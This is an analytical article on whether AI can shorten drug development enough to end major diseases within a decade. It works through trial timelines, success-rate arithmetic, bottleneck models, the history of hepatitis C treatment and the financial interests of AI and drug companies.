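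Narasimhan's forecast of eight years can therefore come true only if discovery becomes instant or the later stages get shorter. If AI saves two years before human trials, trials and review must still shrink from eight years to six.

He had explained at an Anthropic event in June where such savings might come from. MedCity News reports that he divided the 12 years into time spent finding information, organising the work, and waiting for biological results in cells, animals and people. He said the biological part was about 60% of the total, or 7.2 years, and that "we're stuck with" it. The other two parts make up the remaining 4.8 years, and AI would have to eliminate four of those, or 83%, to bring the total down to eight.

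That is a demanding target. In June, Narasimhan even suggested that the total could fall to "seven or eight" years, but seven is less than the 7.2 years he said the industry could not avoid. His 60% was a round number, so the difference may mean nothing.

Accounts of the Financial Times interview agree on the figures but differ on how firmly he stated them. קאהאן presents the eight years as an estimate, while 自由時報 says Novartis hopes to achieve it. In June he had thought AI might double the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from 8% to 16%, but by November he hoped for 12%. According to 赵, he expected AI's effect to fall between the AI companies' high hopes and the drug industry's scepticism.

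The prediction that drug development will take eight years "within a decade" could mean two things. If it means that drugs approved in late 2036 will have taken eight years, companies must start work on them in late 2028, so most of the time savings must come soon. If it means that a drug project begun in 2036 will take eight years, patients will get the drug in 2044.

Bristol Myers Squibb has a similar goal. Its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said at the June event that the company aimed to use AI to cut its development cycle times by 30% and was on course to do better. Cutting the whole 12 years by 30% would leave 8.4 years. Boerner still warned against promises of "curing cancer in our lifetime".

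### More drugs as well as sooner ones

Faster development gets each drug to patients sooner, but by itself it does not permanently raise the number of new drugs approved each year. If companies start as many projects as before and the same share fail, approvals rise while development times are shrinking, then return to their old rate. To get more drugs every year, companies need to test more candidates or have fewer of them fail.

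Narasimhan's 8% is the industry's average success rate from first human trial to approval. At that rate, companies test 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 candidates for every drug approved. They would test 8.3 at a 12% success rate and 6.25 at the 16% he mentioned in June.

If 12% of drug candidates succeeded instead of 8%, the same number of candidates would produce 50% more drugs. Drugmakers launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, so a similar increase would mean about 118 a year. That would be a large gain for patients, but far short of Amodei's tenfold pace.

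A patient with a particular disease needs at least one drug for it to succeed. Suppose that companies test either 10 or 20 candidates against the disease, and that each one's success is independent of the others'. The chance of getting at least one approved drug is:

| Success rate per candidate | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 57% | 81% |
| 12% | 72% | 92% |
| 16% | 83% | 97% |

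Doubling the number of candidates from 10 to 20 helps about as much as doubling the success rate from 8% to 16%. Faster discovery could supply the extra ten, but companies would have to pay for ten more sets of trials and find patients for them. The calculation also overstates the chance of success when all the drugs are based on the same idea. If all 20 act on the same target and that target is wrong, they will probably all fail.

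Getting a drug even a few years sooner can also save many lives. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide. A drug that prevented 1% of those deaths and arrived four years sooner would save nearly 400,000 lives in those four years, if everyone who needed it could get it. The Decoder reports that Narasimhan similarly argued that improvements that seem modest add up, because big drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development.

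### Counting back from late 2036

The table shows the latest date a drug could enter human trials and still win approval by late 2036, when Amodei's decade ends, for several possible durations of trials and review. It also applies each duration to Anthropic's muscular dystrophy treatment, assuming it enters human trials in late 2028, the earliest date the company expects.

| Time from first trial to approval | Latest start for approval by late 2036 | Earliest approval of Anthropic's candidate |
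|---|---|---|
| 10 years (the 2025 median) | Late 2026 | Late 2038 |
| 8 years (Narasimhan's average) | Late 2028 | Late 2036 |
| 5 years (half the median) | Late 2031 | Late 2033 |
| 4 years (half Narasimhan's average) | Late 2032 | Late 2032 |

If Anthropic's drug took the average time Narasimhan gave, it would win approval just as the decade ended, assuming no delays. At the average success rate, it would have an 8% chance of approval. Some drugs for rare diseases move faster than average, so it could be approved sooner. But it would treat muscular dystrophy, which isn't in any of the four groups of illness that Amodei named.

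Halving the time in trials also gives researchers more time to try another drug if the first one fails. Suppose a drug enters trials in late 2028 and fails halfway through. If the path from trials to approval takes four years, the drug would fail in late 2030. If AI helped to produce a replacement within a year, it could enter trials in late 2031 and win approval in late 2035. If the path takes eight years, the first drug would fail in late 2032, and even a replacement ready the same day could not win approval before late 2040.

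Fast discovery therefore helps much more when trials are also fast. If trials take eight years, fast discovery can improve the first attempts, but researchers will have no time to learn from them before the deadline.

These dates are based on averages, and some drugs, such as adagrasib, take much less time. A few remarkable drugs that enter trials in the early 2030s could still meet the deadline, but Amodei's prediction requires enough of them to end four large groups of illness.

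### Where the clock starts

Narasimhan's 12 years begin when a company starts developing a drug. Amodei is thinking about a longer period. 赵 reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said it could take decades to get from a good idea to a treatment. Part of that time goes into learning what causes a disease and how to study it, and AI might save far more time there than in a single drug project.

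The history of hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly damages the liver, supports him. Scientists identified the virus in 1989 but needed another ten years to get its genetic material to copy itself reliably in laboratory cells. That gave chemists a practical way to test possible drugs. In 2007 the American company Pharmasset discovered sofosbuvir, which became the basis of the first widely used pills to cure the infection. Human testing began around 2010, and the FDA approved the drug in December 2013.

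About 21 of those 25 years passed before the first human trial. If AI had made that part ten times as fast, the whole process would have taken about six years (21 ÷ 10 + 4). That would have saved about 19 years, counting from the scientific discovery, compared with less than four in the calculation that starts with a drug project.

This is close to a best case. Much of the 21 years was spent on experiments and on trials of weaker drugs. Better ideas could have made some of that work less necessary, but nobody could have done it ten times as fast. Hepatitis C also has a single known cause, the virus, whereas the cause of Alzheimer's is still uncertain.

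### Does the slowest step set the limit?

Speeding up part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and the formula at the start of this section is a case of it. Economists apply a similar idea to automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. If the remaining tasks are essential and hard to replace, they limit growth however good the machines become at everything else.

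A shortage of one input slows medical progress less if more of another can make up for it. Suppose progress has two equally important inputs, thinking and testing, and AI multiplies only the thinking. The table compares four ways of combining the inputs, from no substitution to perfect substitution.

| How the inputs combine | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
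| The smaller input decides | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| Ordinary average | 5.5 times | 50.5 times | None |

The 12-year calculation uses the harmonic mean, but with less weight on the part that AI speeds up. Work before human trials takes four of the 12 years, so even if AI cut that time to zero, the whole process would be 1.5 times as fast (12 ÷ 8).

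People can sometimes ease a bottleneck by moving to the slow task. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader considered programmers who spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, and their output would at most double. A drug company can likewise move money from chemistry to trials, but it can't use its chemists in place of the patients that trials need.

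Even AI research has this problem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for its models to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment.

Better models come from better methods and more computing power. Cotra reasoned that if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments were about equally important and combined them using the geometric mean, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally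 report a speed-up of about 12 times.

This rough estimate suggests that making researchers ten times as fast may only double the pace of progress, even in a field where experiments run on computers. If the same ratio applied to the work before human trials, a new drug would still take ten years. The gain in biology could well be smaller, because its experiments depend on living cells and animals.

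The strongest reply is that these models use a fixed list of necessary steps, some of which abundant AI might remove or bypass. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, although much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

Researchers have found ways to avoid slow steps before. Hepatitis C can take 20 to 30 years to cause liver failure or cancer, and no company could wait that long for a trial result. Researchers instead counted patients as cured if a blood test found no virus 12 weeks after treatment ended.

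Doctors had already followed hepatitis C patients who cleared the virus on older drugs. The virus rarely came back, and those patients had less liver disease later, so there was evidence that clearing the virus could be trusted as a surrogate endpoint. An AI that found equally good surrogate endpoints for other diseases would overturn the 12-year calculation, but those endpoints would need similar evidence.

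Some bottlenecks are also human rules and habits, which people can change without learning anything new about biology. Anthropic acknowledges that many aspects of speeding up drug development have more to do with "policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science. By Narasimhan's June figures, delays in finding information and organising the work take up 4.8 of the 12 years, so removing all of them would make the process about 1.7 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from shortening the biological part.

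Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, doubts that biology will speed up as engineering has. He coined the phrase "Andy Grove Fallacy", after a former head of the chipmaker Intel who criticised drug companies in 2007 for lacking his industry's urgency. The fallacy is to assume that people can learn how an evolved system works as quickly as they can improve one they built.

Amodei largely accepted Lowe's premise at the June event. He called biology a "super messy evolved system" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*), but argued that AI differs from earlier engineering tools because it can help people understand that system, though he said he could not be confident about this. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who appeared with him and had led the Novo Nordisk research behind the drug semaglutide, expected a better understanding of drugs and their targets to raise success rates,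 but said people would probably have to listen to Lowe for another ten years.

### From a cure to the end of a disease

Patients can also wait years for a drug after it is approved. Pills available for the past decade cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients in 8 to 12 weeks, with few side effects. Yet by the end of 2022, only about 20% of people with the chronic infection had received them, according to the World Health Organization's *Global hepatitis report 2024*. About 50 million people still had the infection, which killed roughly 240,000 that year.

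Treatment also has to outpace new infections. About 12.5 million people received the pills between 2015 and 2022, or roughly 1.6 million a year, while about a million a year caught the virus. There is no vaccine, and a cured patient can catch the virus again.

The main obstacle is that most people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, because it can cause no symptoms for decades. Doctors had diagnosed only 36% of infections by the end of 2022. The remaining 64% of infected people made up four fifths of those who had gone untreated, and they would have missed out even if every diagnosed patient had taken the pills.

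Price was a larger obstacle at first. Sofosbuvir went on sale in the United States at $84,000 for a 12-week course, and many insurers paid only for patients whose livers were badly damaged. Some refused patients who drank alcohol or used drugs. Generic versions now cost as little as $60 a course in some poorer countries, but patients there may still lack a clinic that can test and treat them. In rich countries, many infected people inject drugs, are in prison or have no stable home, and health services often fail to reach them.

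The problem persists even in the wealthy United States. In 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined the records of about a million Americans who had tested positive for the virus since 2013. Only about a third had later tests showing that it was gone. Some of the rest may have been cured without a follow-up test, but probably not most of them.

Egypt has done far better. About 10% of its population once had hepatitis C, one of the highest rates in the world, partly because health workers had reused needles in an earlier campaign against a parasitic disease. The government negotiated a low price for sofosbuvir in 2014, and Egyptian companies later made cheaper versions. Starting in October 2018, health workers tested nearly 50 million people in seven months and offered free treatment to those with the virus. By 2023 the infection rate had fallen below 1%.

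AI might help by searching medical records for people likely to be infected, but someone still has to test them, provide the pills and pay for both. The same gap exists for heart disease, one of Amodei's four groups. High blood pressure is a leading cause of heart attacks and strokes, and cheap, effective drugs for it have been available for decades. Yet the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that only about one in five of the 1.4 billion people with the condition had it under control.

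Egypt took about nine years after first buying sofosbuvir to bring hepatitis C close to elimination. At that pace, regulators would have to approve a new cure by late 2027 for it to bring another disease close to elimination by late 2036, so the cure would almost certainly have to be in late-stage trials today.

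## Do money and position explain who believes what?

Money helps explain how each side talks, but it is a poor guide to who is right. Most people in the dispute have reasons to sound optimistic and reasons to sound cautious. Anthropic sells AI to nearly all the largest drug companies, and the head of one of those companies sits on Anthropic's board. The companies whose leaders reject the ten-year forecast are also buying AI.

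### What Anthropic gains from the promise

Amodei's "relics of the past" video came out nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The company sold them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. It raised about $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to 虎嗅网's *全球最大规模IPO、10大药企9家买单，Anthropic刚刚上市* (2026), which calls the listing the largest stock market debut in history. By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at about $1.27 trillion.

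At that price, investors are expecting a lot of growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company was worth nearly 19 times a year's revenue at that quarterly rate. Some of the growth could come from medicine. Anthropic noted in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, that the world would spend more than $2 trillion on medicines in 2026 (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc*, 2026), and one percent of that is more than $20 billion.

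Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October. The next day it published its partners' results and announced its own drug programmes. In *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, Ellis-Taitt (2026) considers this sequence telling.

Anthropic's prospectus made a weaker claim than Amodei did in the video, where his only qualification was "I think". CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* quotes the prospectus's description of AI as "potentially curing diseases", including cancer. 刘 reports that the prospectus also warned that Anthropic's life science work might fail. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers check every line.

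The share sale can't explain where Amodei's belief came from, because he had set it out two years earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic was raising private money then too, but a sales pitch would not have needed the essay's long discussion of the limits on how much AI can speed up research. Amodei has also written that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The sale better explains why the phrase "if everything goes right" had disappeared by November 2026.

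Anthropic doesn't report how much it earns from medicine. Nine of the ten largest drug companies each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September. That comes to at least $900,000, and probably far more, but Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### What Isomorphic's investors are betting on

Hassabis's company, Isomorphic, has raised even more money relative to its results. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the $5 billion round in November, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, made another significant investment. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May. These were the two largest investments in any biotech company this year, and Isomorphic has yet to test a drug in people.

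At Deloitte's average of $2.67 billion per drug, the combined $7.1 billion would pay for fewer than three drugs. The investors must therefore expect Isomorphic to develop drugs much more cheaply than others do, or to develop much better ones. They don't need it to cure most diseases, because ten good drugs could earn them a large return even if cancer and Alzheimer's remained common.

### What drug companies gain from doubt

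Part of a large drug company's value comes from experience that is hard to copy, such as running trials in dozens of countries and dealing with regulators. If investors decided AI could replace this experience, drug companies' shares would fall. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* notes that Anthropic could also become a competitor. Anthropic's executives, however, have said it may concentrate on neglected diseases. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova told Ellis-Taitt's publication, Capsul, that he expects a leading AI company to buy an entire drug company in 2027.

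The MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarises argues that experience in the drug industry matters, but without a drug company's interest in saying so. It points out that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company, and that doing so takes factories, regulatory staff and a sales force of several thousand people.

But drug companies would also profit from optimism. Deloitte expected the 20 large companies it follows to earn a return of 7% on their late-stage research in 2025, according to 刘. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the figure was 2.9%, a poor return for such risky work. A chief executive who persuaded investors that AI would soon make research far cheaper would raise the value of his company. The caution of Ricks and Soriot is therefore hard to explain by self-interest alone.

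Experience is a simpler explanation than money or position. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children will know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars". In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The MD Anderson cancer hospital in Texas later spent about $62 million on a project with IBM's Watson, the best-known AI of its day, and shelved it before it entered routine care.

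People can be far too optimistic about cancer without a financial motive. Von Eschenbach, for example, was a public official with no shares to sell, though he did have a budget to defend.

### The two camps overlap

Narasimhan is the clearest example of someone with ties to both sides. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026 while remaining chief executive of Novartis, 自由時報 reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose him, rather than its shareholders, as the company announced at the time. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic set up the trust to help balance profit against the company's legal duty to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

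When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, he praised the company for "setting the standard for how AI should be developed", according to BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma*. Seven months later, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times published his rejection of the cancer forecast. His doubt is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest in a high share price. But it also suited Novartis, whose shares had dropped in September after two of its drugs failed in quick succession, according to Bilanz's *Novartis-CEO Vas Narasimhan gerät unter Druck* (2026). Those failures gave him recent evidence that biology is hard and a reason to want investors to agree.

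Investors also have ties to both sides. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia each bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, 虎嗅网 reports. Google's parent also backs Isomorphic, which works with Lilly and Novartis and signed a research deal with Merck two days after its November funding round. In January 2026 Nvidia and Lilly announced a joint AI laboratory and said they plan to invest up to $1 billion in it over five years.

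| Person | Reasons to sound optimistic | Reasons to sound cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic was selling shares and wants to grow in medicine | Investors can sue over misleading claims |
| Hassabis | Isomorphic needs billions before it has a drug to sell | Its first human trials may fail |
| Ricks | Lilly invests in AI and lets other companies use its models | Lilly's experience is worth more if AI can't replace it |
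| Narasimhan | He is a director of Anthropic, and Novartis uses AI throughout its research | Novartis's experience is worth more too, and its drugs have recently failed |

### What drug companies say and what they spend

Drug companies use AI widely, despite the "complete BS" remark. According to 虎嗅网, more than 50,000 people at Lilly actively use Claude. About 60,000 at Sanofi use a Claude-based assistant every day. Pfizer's chief scientist says the company uses AI "for everything", and in May it presented its own generative model, FLOWR.

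None of this contradicts what their leaders say about cures. Leiden, whose words were the harshest, was talking about AI that finds drugs by itself. A company can save thousands of hours on documents and chemistry and still expect its trials to take as long as before.

The size of the investments is more revealing, because it roughly fits Ricks's prediction of "steady and incremental" progress. If Lilly and Nvidia spend the full $1 billion, that is $200 million a year between them. Even if Lilly paid all of it, that would be less than 2% of the roughly $11 billion it spent on research and development in 2024. If Ricks privately believed that AI would end cancer and Alzheimer's within ten years, he would have good reason to spend much more. However, these figures don't include Lilly's AI projects outside the joint laboratory.

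Lilly and Novartis were also cautious in the contracts they signed with Isomorphic in January 2024. Both wanted a share of any success but left most of the risk with Isomorphic. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and together they promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work reached agreed milestones. Less than 3% of the possible total was guaranteed.

Regeneron, whose president said AI would not miraculously tell researchers what to do, bid $256 million in 2025 for 23andMe, a genetic testing company that held DNA records from millions of customers. It lost to another bidder. The bid fits the view that medicine is short of human data, but Regeneron already owns a great deal of such data, so it also profits when others share that view.

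Ricks's preference for specialised models also fits Lilly's commercial interests. Since 2025 Lilly has let smaller biotech companies use models trained on its research data in return for some of their own data. Lilly's investment alone doesn't show whether Ricks invested in specialised models because he thinks they work best or praises them because Lilly has invested in them.

### Would slowing AI cost lives?

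During a public debate on AI safety in September 2026, supporters of rapid development said that slowing the most advanced AI would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski replied that rhetoric "is no substitute for results". They noted that venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies since 2020, yet very few of the resulting medicines had got past Phase 2.

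The strength of the supporters' argument depends on which forecast is right. If AI is about to end most cancer deaths, a one-year delay would result in millions more deaths. Even if AI leads only to one more drug that prevents 1% of those deaths, the same delay would result in nearly 100,000.

A pause in developing new models would also cause less delay than it might seem. Drug companies could keep using their existing models, and the pause would hardly affect drugs already in trials. Because clinical testing takes 8 to 10 years, a pause in 2027 would mostly affect medicines due for approval from the mid-2030s. Limits on the largest general models might not apply to specialised ones such as AlphaFold.

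The lack of results is good evidence against the claim that AI-designed drugs are already saving many lives, but weaker evidence against a claim about the 2030s, because trials take so long. The supporters' argument for going faster has a larger gap, because it doesn't weigh the lives that earlier medicines might save against the harm that slower development might prevent, which was the subject of the safety debate. Anthropic told investors about both possibilities in the same prospectus, which pharmaphorum quotes as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI.

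### Why a motive does not refute a claim

People often respond to Amodei by pointing out that he was selling shares, and to drug executives by pointing out that they fear competition. Both observations are fair and affect how much weight the statements deserve as evidence, but neither shows that anyone is wrong.

Suppose a reader gives the ten-year forecast a 10% chance before hearing from Amodei. Suppose also that he would make the forecast with 90% probability if it were true, and with 60% probability if it were false, because it helps his company either way. By Bayes' rule, hearing him say it should raise the reader's estimate to:

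0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

An equally well-informed person with nothing to gain might make this forecast only 10% of the time when it is false, so hearing it from them should raise the estimate from 10% to 50%. If Amodei would make the forecast whether or not it were true, the estimate should stay at 10%, but his motive alone should never lower it. Likewise, Leiden's denial may lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but his motive alone should never raise it.

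Readers can also check the arguments without considering who makes them. Amodei's point that stronger drugs need smaller trials follows from statistics, and public records support Ricks's point that trials take longer than anything else in drug development. Money matters most for claims that nobody can check yet, such as how much biology a future AI will be able to work out.

### What people with less at stake expect

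Eric Topol, the best-known academic doctor in the dispute, wrote a hopeful book about AI in medicine, *Deep Medicine*, in 2019, so his reputation rests partly on the technology succeeding. Yet he calls it impossible to cure all four groups of illness within ten years. Trey Ideker, the cancer researcher, was more hopeful, but he predicted a massive dent in cancer rather than its end. Academics also have interests, including research grants and reputations, and two people who chose to speak publicly may not represent their profession. But their views make it harder to dismiss doubts about the ten-year date as drug industry self-interest.

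Surveys cover more people, but their questions are less directly about the dispute. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve.

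Anthropic's staff had a financial reason for optimism when they were surveyed in August, three months before the share sale. They also see new models before the public does. Either the financial motive or the early access could produce the 52-point gap, and the survey can't separate their effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a harder question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). A panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' date was 2047. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years began then, they would end between 2052 and 2057. But his "powerful AI" doesn't have to master every such occupation, so it could arrive earlier.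 The panel also answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

In its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center asked directly about medicine, but only whether AI would do good over the next 20 years.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes |
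| US adults | The same | 39% yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work, if it does so this century? | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
| AI experts, Pew | Will AI have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years? | 84% yes |
| US adults, Pew | The same | 44% yes |

None of these groups estimated when any disease would end. Someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still agree with Ricks, because a discovery can take many years to become a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and two of them won the Nobel Prize for it in 2020. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Leiden's company, Vertex, developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics. If a discovery that AI made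 in 2030 also took 11 years to lead to an approved treatment, the approval would come in 2041.
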